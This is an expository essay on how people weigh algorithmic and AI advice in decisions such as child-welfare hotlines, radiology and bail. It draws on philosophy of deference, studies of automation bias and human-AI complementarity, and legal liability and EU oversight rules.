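Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", so his argument gives no reason to ignore a fact that the adviser lacks. In the earlier example, a nurse reported that a convicted child abuser had moved in with an unflagged family. If preemption covered everything the worker knew, the worker would have to accept the 2.5 percent risk for unflagged families unless there were grounds to stop treating the machine as an authority. On Lackey's view, the worker adds the conviction to the evidence.

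In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower kind of preemption, which gives the same result as Lackey's view in this case. He argues that an expert has usually considered the evidence a layperson has, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict risks counting it twice. But this doesn't apply to evidence that the layperson has reason to think the expert missed. The worker knows that the machine's records cover one state and that the conviction was in another, so the conviction still counts.

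The odds rule shows how close these two positions are. If an adviser has already used a piece of evidence correctly and reports an exact probability, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the report, so multiplying the odds by it gives the same result as setting the evidence aside. If the adviser lacked the evidence, both Grundmann and Lackey let it count in full.

Grundmann and Lackey disagree about evidence that the adviser had but may have used badly. Grundmann would set it aside, while Lackey would give it some weight. Lackey is right that such evidence can matter, but a person who often finds fault with the adviser's reasoning will probably make many of the bad overrides that Meehl warned about. A worker should therefore want evidence of a mistake, such as a wrong entry in the family's records, before reweighing facts that the algorithm already had.

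Grundmann's argument also works less well for a simple flag than for an exact probability. The machine may have taken into account that a family was new to the agency, but its flag doesn't show how much difference that made. Among flagged families, the risk was 14 percent for new ones and 57 percent for those the agency had investigated before. A worker who has those figures should use them, even though the machine also had the information about whether the family was new.

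Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the debate to machines. He warns that a machine's good record may lead people to assume that its output already takes their reasons into account. He proposes that people defer to a reliable AI system by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question falls outside the area in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence that the system's output plausibly does not take into account.

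Lange presents this as a way of weighing all the evidence, but in practice deferring by default is close to Grundmann's view. When someone has new evidence, Lange suggests either giving it to the system and asking for an updated assessment, or weighing it against the original one. A doctor using a chatbot can give it the new evidence, but the hotline's machine can't take in what the caller said, so the worker has to weigh that against the machine's assessment.

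### A procedure without a computer

A person can do this weighing with a pencil, provided the agency has supplied the machine's track record, a list of the information it uses and a threshold for action:

1. **Start with the track record.** Imagine 100 cases with this recommendation. For a flagged family, 37 involve serious harm and 63 do not. If there is a reliable figure for a narrower group that includes this family, use that instead.
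2. **List what you know about the case, and cross out what the machine already used.** Also cross out repetition. If a teacher and a grandmother both heard the same story from an aunt, count it once.
3. **Judge what remains as a whole.** Out of ten harmful cases with this recommendation, in how many would you expect to see this evidence? In how many out of ten harmless ones?
4. **Scale down the two numbers from the first step.** If you would expect the evidence in four out of ten harmful cases and eight out of ten harmless ones, 37 becomes about 15 and 63 becomes about 50.
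5. **Apply the threshold.** This agency treats a miss as five times as bad as a needless investigation, so multiply the harmful number by five. Investigate if the result is larger than the harmless number. Here, 75 is larger than 50, so send an investigator.
6. **Try other numbers that you find believable.** If the decision stays the same, act on it. If it changes, look for the fact that would settle it, and if there is no time, act on your best estimate.

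These numbers apply if the machine had already used some of the information from the reassuring home visit. If it had used none, the worker would expect such a good visit in only two out of ten harmful cases. The number of harmful cases would then be about 7, and five times that is 35, which is less than 50, so the worker would close the referral. To find out which calculation is right, the worker can call the home visitor and ask what she entered in the database.

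## How well do people combine their judgment with a machine's?

Few people work through a procedure like this on every case. Most look at the advice and the case, then decide. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, a machine alone, and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they expressed every difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results usually vary.

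In the experiments, people with a machine's help did better than people without it, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, the experiments did not find complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

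The outcome depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people were more accurate than the machine, the combination beat both, with a lead of 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. Where the machine was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 short of the machine. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
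| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The machine was equally accurate at identifying birds and detecting fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine, so the people identifying birds could use its help when they needed it and ignore it otherwise. People who can't recognise fake reviews probably also can't tell when the machine has misjudged one.

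An agency that can't lawfully or safely automate a decision has to choose between assisted and unassisted staff, and in these experiments assisted people usually did better. The results therefore don't imply that agencies should stop giving scores to their staff. The experiments predate today's best models, and their results varied greatly. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance.

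### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

A good machine can fail to help even when the people using it have useful information of their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease in past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. In some cases they also saw a machine's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The machine was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but never received clinical histories. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

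By that standard, the machine was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18 percent closer to the machine's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4 percent.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the machine gave a disease a very low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a disease was absent.

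Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, the first of which is underweighting. They estimate that the radiologists gave the machine's evidence about 26 percent of the weight it should get if it were independent evidence, and their own judgment 88 percent of its proper weight. In the odds rule, a weight of 26 percent means raising the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.26. At the invented hotline, this would reduce the flag's ratio from 5.33 to about 1.5. A worker who knew only the base rate and the flag would then put the risk at 15 percent instead of 37 percent, just below the agency's threshold, and would close every flagged referral. The total weighted harm would rise from 235 to 500, the same as closing every referral without a machine.

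The second mistake is correlation neglect, or counting shared evidence twice. This can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction, whereas underweighting alone only makes the machine less helpful, because the estimate still moves toward the truth but not far enough. Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of patients, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray puts the chance at 60 percent. The machine puts it at 30 percent. If the machine's figure rests on separate evidence, it should raise the radiologist's estimate, because it is three times the base rate, and the odds rule gives 85 percent. But if the machine's figure is based on the same shadow, the radiologist should probably lower the estimate.

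The participants made much the same mistake as the radiologist. When the machine gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their estimates on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

Laziness and distrust don't seem to explain the results. The radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient, and seeing the machine's predictions slowed them by about 4 percent, or seven seconds. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and only 16 percent of participants thought the machine was inaccurate. About 48 percent improved with its help. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

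### A judge with and without a score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from a trial of a risk-assessment tool in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether people who have been arrested must post cash bail or can be released without it. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The researchers randomised which cases came with the tool's output.

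The detailed figures, from a 2024 version of the paper, cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 percent of cases where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, and in 25 percent where the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore influenced some decisions, but it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. An error meant requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The judge required cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases, with or without the recommendation.

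This comparison works despite selective labels. The score was provided in randomly chosen cases, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. If one group has fewer offenders among those released, the judge must have required cash bail from more of the people in that group who would have offended.

The score's performance alone is harder to measure, since it never decided anyone's bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this difficulty to people whom the machine would have released but the human did not. In Dane County, they made up 9 percent of the cases in which the judge worked without the score. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. Even at its best, it would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did.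 The score recommended cash bail in 37 percent of the cases that the judge decided without it, while the judge required cash bail in 25 percent.

The Dane County result seems to contradict the earlier finding by Angelova and colleagues that 90 percent of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate accuracy from leniency. The Dane County study tested the recommendations as they stood, so a formula that was too strict would do badly even if its predictions were good.

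The result also depends on how bad each error is. For new violent crime, the judge did better than the score alone as long as a wrongful release was no more than about three times as bad as needless cash bail. Above that ratio, it was unclear from the data which was better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids in other courts have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

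### When the machine starts to fail

One reason to keep a person in charge is that the person might notice when the machine malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but its advice was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

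The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They did worse than the system at the start. Later they did better than the system, but worse than people who judged the same sounds without advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so a participant who noticed this could have got every answer right by reversing them.

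Half of the participants had to record their own verdict before seeing the advice. This did not help overall, although the researchers had expected that forming an opinion first would protect people from bad recommendations. In the last block, these participants got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. The participants who recorded a verdict first also became less confident in their unaided verdicts during the experiment, but those verdicts did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96 percent accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

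In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't be certain how much of the final drop came from the bad advice. The mismatch probably wasn't the main cause, because people who judged the same mismatched recordings before seeing the advice did about as well as in earlier blocks. A real system might fail more slowly or less completely, and a doctor would usually have more information about the patient than a heart sound.

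Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

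| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of these cases wrong. The table compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

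A missing flag can mislead people too. Sánchez also reports a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. But it suggests that a hotline worker might listen less carefully to a call about an unflagged family, even though any cases of serious harm the algorithm misses are among those families.

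### Learning from patients who contradict the machine

People might correct for bad advice if they could see how their decisions turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because recovery rates were the same for both groups.

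In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
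| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Barely sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Barely sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians believed that the drug worked better for the patients with the more promising label. Following the labels also made the labels harder to disprove. In the first experiment, physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. A hotline has a similar problem if it investigates nearly every flagged family and almost no others.

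The label did not distort every rating in the first experiment, since the average for "barely sensitive" patients was almost exactly right. Participants overrated the drug for the others. In the second experiment, the labels can explain the gap between the two groups of patients, but not necessarily the belief that a useless drug worked. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians worked without labels for comparison.

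Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. This justification weakens as evidence accumulates. The physicians' general attitudes to AI made no significant difference in the first experiment, the only one that measured them.

### Too much trust and too little

Some people reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

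Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

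Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how easily people could see the machine's errors. Participants in the aversion experiments saw the model's mistakes, while those in the heart-sound experiment had to detect the mistakes themselves, from sounds they found hard to classify. People therefore seem most likely to reject a machine when its errors are obvious and they feel confident in their own judgment, and to follow it too far when they are unsure and its errors are hard to recognise.

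Both tendencies can appear in the same workplace. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The drop in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned to trust a good system or that they stopped checking it. Patient deaths did not change, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show which explanation is right.

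The same person can also trust a machine too little in some cases and too much in others. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the machine too little weight on average, yet its uncertain predictions made them less accurate. So telling people to trust machines more, or less, would correct some errors and worsen others.

Experiments that concentrate on wrong advice can also make people look more gullible than they are. Anyone who gives weight to a good machine's advice will sometimes make a mistake by following it, and this doesn't show that they gave it too much weight. The evidence of automation bias is stronger when people keep following a machine after it has become less accurate than they are, as many did in the heart-sound experiment. The problem isn't limited to machines, either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by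 a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### What can a person add to a better machine?

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and machines together did best where people outperformed the machine. Such cases are becoming rarer as machines improve. In the chest X-ray experiment, the machine was already more accurate than most of the radiologists.

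It can be difficult for people to improve on a much stronger machine. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 83 out of 100 very hard cases, physicians working alone correctly diagnose 36, and the physicians are as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The physicians would then correctly diagnose about six of the 17 cases that the AI gets wrong, but misdiagnose about 53 of the 83 that it gets right.

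A physician who overrode the AI in exactly those six cases would raise the total from 83 to 89. But one who recognised only three of the six, and also rejected one in 20 of the 53 correct answers, would lose about as many cases as they gained. In practice, the net gain would probably be even smaller, because cases that are hard for an AI are likely to be hard for physicians too.

People may fail to use a machine's help even when it is available. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impressions, but they did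 not test either explanation.

Machines have helped doctors more when the advice is easy to check. In a trial of 685 people having colonoscopies, software marked suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. A doctor can look at a marked spot and decide whether it is a growth, but checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain the contrasting results, though no trial has tested it directly.

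If a machine is better than a person at interpreting the evidence they share, the person will usually make the decision worse by reinterpreting it. The person can still contribute evidence that the machine lacks. Clinical histories made the radiologists more accurate, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a perfect combination of human and machine judgments would have outperformed the machine alone. The GPT-4 trial used written cases, so the physicians had no patient to examine. On a ward, someone has to notice that a patient is hiding pain or has misunderstood a question. But if the machine can take in that observation, the person may do more good by reporting it accurately than by deciding how much it should change the diagnosis.

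## Why does cooperation take more effort than either alternative?

A hotline worker without a machine has to form a view of the family and record a decision. Under full automation, the worker has almost nothing to do. A worker who takes cooperation seriously has to:

- form their own view from the call and the records
- read the machine's recommendation
- recall how often such recommendations are wrong
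- check whether the family resembles those in the training sample
- resolve any disagreement with the machine
- justify the result to a supervisor, a court or the family
- keep the skills that an independent view requires

Choosing whether to consult a machine is an additional decision. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* points out that a clinician must first judge whether there is evidence that a language model is safe and effective for the problem at hand.

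Suppose a manual decision at the hypothetical hotline takes 30 minutes, including the call, and an automated one takes 1 minute of clerical work. A worker who uses the algorithm's advice needs 5 minutes to read the recommendation, recall the error rates and compare the family with the training sample. The worker and the machine disagree in one case in five, and resolving and justifying each disagreement takes 40 minutes, which adds an average of 8 minutes per case.

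| Minutes per referral | Manual | Automated | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Handling the recommendation | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Resolving and justifying disagreement (average) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 1 | 43 |

For 1,000 referrals, full automation takes about 17 hours of staff time, manual decisions take 500 and cooperation takes 717. An agency with 500 staff hours could handle fewer than 700 of the referrals through cooperation.

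These times are invented, but cooperation will take longer than a manual decision whenever the worker does the whole manual job plus anything more. It could be quicker only if the machine shortened the first task, in this example from 30 minutes to under 17. A tool might do that by finding the relevant records faster. But a worker may also spend less time considering the family because the machine has already supplied an answer, which leaves less independent judgment to combine with that answer.

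The table gives no time for keeping one's skills, because a worker who forms a view of every family gets the practice anyway. People who stop forming their own views may lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the centres adopted it and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is an early warning rather than proof that the doctors lost skill.

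### Why people stop checking

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they think people are slow and unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. When the computer weighs more information than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting its decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour, and operators who only watch gradually forget how to do the job themselves.

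A hotline worker is better placed than Bainbridge's operator, because the worker has spoken to the caller and the machine has not. But the worker may still stop looking for mistakes. The more reliable a machine becomes, the harder it is for its supervisor to stay engaged enough to catch its failures, which philosophers have called the control problem. Experts are about as prone to it as novices, and training does little to prevent it. It seems to be worst when the supervisor has to attend to other work at the same time.

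People stay alert when they supervise a machine that often fails. A machine that almost never fails, such as an automatic gearbox, hardly needs a supervisor. A machine between these extremes is dangerous because it works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes serious mistakes. Some researchers conclude that nobody should use such a machine for high-stakes decisions unless it makes far fewer errors than a skilled person.

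The same machine can be in the dangerous range for one kind of recommendation and outside it for another. At the invented hotline, 63 percent of flags are false alarms, so workers will probably keep questioning them. But 97.5 percent of unflagged families are not cases of serious harm. A worker who looks closely at every unflagged family will find serious harm in only about one in 39, and could easily stop looking.

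It can even be reasonable to stop checking an algorithm's decisions. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) works out when an organisation should pay people to check them. The benefit depends on how often the algorithm is wrong, how many of its decisions people check, and how much better a right decision is than a wrong one. Checking is worthwhile only if this benefit exceeds the cost.

Following the hotline's machine leads to a weighted harm of 235 per 1,000 referrals, so perfect checking would prevent an average of 0.235 per referral. If a better machine made a tenth as many errors of each kind, checking would prevent only 0.0235 per referral, but each check would take as long as before. The formula also assumes that people correct every error they check, which makes checking look more worthwhile than it is.

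In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) model someone who can learn more about a case by examining it closely, but finds this mentally taxing and so decides how much attention to give it. The machine provides accurate information about part of the evidence, which the person gets without any mental effort. In the model, this help can make the person work harder, and it does so when they are most short of time.

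A simplified version for the hotline shows why. In it, the two errors still have weights of 1 and 5, and a thorough check always reveals the truth. Without the machine, a worker who doesn't check should close every referral, at an expected harm of 10 percent of 5, or 0.5. A check prevents that harm, so it is worth 0.5. For a flagged family, a worker who doesn't check should investigate, at an expected harm of 0.63, so a check is worth slightly more than it is without the machine. For an unflagged family, a check is worth only 0.13.

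A worker so busy that the time for a check is worth 0.55 on the same scale would check nobody without the machine and all 215 flagged families with it. A worker with more time, who values the time for a check at 0.3, would check all 1,000 families without the machine but only the 215 flagged ones with it.

The second worker saves a great deal of effort but misses the 20 endangered children the machine did not flag. In the paper's model, the machine's input always makes decisions more accurate overall, though it can make one kind of error more common. But the model assumes that the machine's report is always true, which is not the case at a hotline.

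Experiments support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people look for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI's help. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn by being right. On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier than solving the problem from scratch.

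Effort can't be the whole explanation. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took slightly longer with the machine's predictions than without them, but still combined the evidence badly.

### Disagreement takes more work than agreement

A worker who agrees with the algorithm has little to explain, and if the decision turns out badly, the file contains two assessments that agreed. A worker who disagrees has to write down reasons and perhaps persuade a supervisor, as Allegheny's staff had to do before closing a referral with the highest-risk label.

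In the invented figures, a referral takes 35 minutes when the worker agrees with the machine's recommendation and 75 when the worker disagrees. A worker who privately disagrees can therefore save 40 minutes by accepting the recommendation anyway. This temptation arises in 200 of every 1,000 referrals, the only ones in which the worker's judgment could change the outcome.

Sánchez cites Sokol, who writes on medical ethics and recommends that doctors record their reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice, other than the fact that the AI gave it. If agencies enforced such a rule, people could no longer avoid paperwork by agreeing with the AI. The rule would also add several minutes to each of the 80 percent of cases in which nobody disagrees.

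### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Doctors who disagree with a machine may also have to defend the decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and one who missed signs of lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

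| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. In the lung cancer case, 79 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Jurors who learned the error rates were more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the third row of the table, the figure they learned is the false omission rate, the share of the machine's negative results that are wrong (2.5 percent at the invented hotline). Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more forgiving of someone who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes too.

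These jurors read summaries without hearing witnesses or discussing the case, so real verdicts could differ. But the experiment is realistic in that a malpractice case reaches a jury only after a patient has come to harm. A radiologist who ignores 50 false alarms won't be praised for it in court, but may be sued for ignoring one correct alarm.

The cautious response is to order another scan whenever the AI flags something. Bernstein worries that this will raise costs and make patients anxious. Sánchez treats it as a plausible but untested hypothesis. If doctors do respond this way, they will in effect use a lower threshold than the one that best serves their patients, because they will be weighing the consequences of a miss for themselves as well as for the patient.

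Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer may give radiologists some protection against malpractice claims. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's answer in view, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for the extra work.

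The protection takes time because two readings may take longer than one, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* It also may not improve decisions, since recording a verdict first brought no overall gain in the heart-sound experiment.

Another experiment suggests that the penalty for disagreeing with a machine depends on what it recommended. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked people to judge a doctor who had chosen a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer who later came to harm. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and had either followed or rejected an AI's advice. The participants included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the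 decision to lay juries.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
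| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group gave a higher average rating when the AI had agreed with the doctor. The difference was significant for both doses among the Americans, only for the unusual dose among the German physicians, and only for the standard dose among other Germans.

The differences are modest, and even the lowest rating is above the midpoint of the scale. Doctors who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice received about the same ratings as those who gave an unusual dose because the AI recommended it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong legal incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care, but can use their own judgment when it recommends something else. The penalty looked larger in Bernstein's experiments, perhaps because missing a bleed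 seems like a plain mistake, while careful doctors can disagree about a dose.

Contracts can also put the risk on the person who decides. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decision to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

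Some of that protection would be fair, because a doctor can't verify every input and may not know that a recommendation relied on an outdated diagnosis. But protecting doctors only when they follow the AI would make disagreeing with it even riskier by comparison.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes careful oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, education and employment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output when necessary, and stop the system.

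This is close to the hotline worker's list of tasks. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have for each case. An agency could buy a suitable system, train its staff well and still give them so many cases that they only have time to click "accept".

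These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The legal scholar Ben Green objects to rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and argues that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide reliably. The policies may do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When it fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to show in advance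 that using the algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and then to submit the plan for public approval.

The AI Act improves on a rule that only requires a human to be present, because it explicitly mentions automation bias. But awareness of the bias may not help much, since general warnings worked inconsistently in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

Green's claim about human ability has exceptions, such as Allegheny's experienced call workers, who could check a wrong score against the records. These exceptions support his demand for evidence about each arrangement, because lawmakers can't assume that overseers elsewhere will have the same advantages.

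### Does cooperation always take longer?

Some recent trials appear to show that cooperation takes less effort. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial called ALLIANCE, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three difficult cases from published reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The others used their normal resources. Physicians with the AI averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3 percent of cases, and the other group's was right in 35.0 percent.

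All the physicians had also given a diagnosis before consulting anything. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy then rose from 22.2 percent to 33.3 percent with the AI and from 23.3 percent to 35.0 percent with ordinary resources. The AI therefore helped physicians about as much as their usual sources did, in less than half the time. That is useful for someone who would otherwise look things up. But the trial compared two kinds of help, so it doesn't show that consulting an AI is quicker than consulting nothing.

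Some physicians may also have been quick because they did little checking. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance on the AI. The AI alone was right in 33.3 percent of cases, and so were the physicians who used it. They would have got that result by copying its first answer, although the match doesn't prove that they did. Their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent, so they were more overconfident after using the AI than before.

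An earlier trial in the same specialty, by an overlapping team, had nearly the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found that students with a language model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 without one. They were more accurate than both the students working alone and the model alone.

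The two trials used different participants, cases and models, so the extra time may not explain the better result. But they illustrate how careful cooperation differs from cooperation in name only. In careful cooperation, the person forms a view that could differ from the machine's and then weighs the two, rather than just approving the machine's answer or never consulting it. Either of those shortcuts can take less time than a properly researched manual decision, and an agency's records may describe both of them, as well as careful cooperation, as a human decision with AI support.

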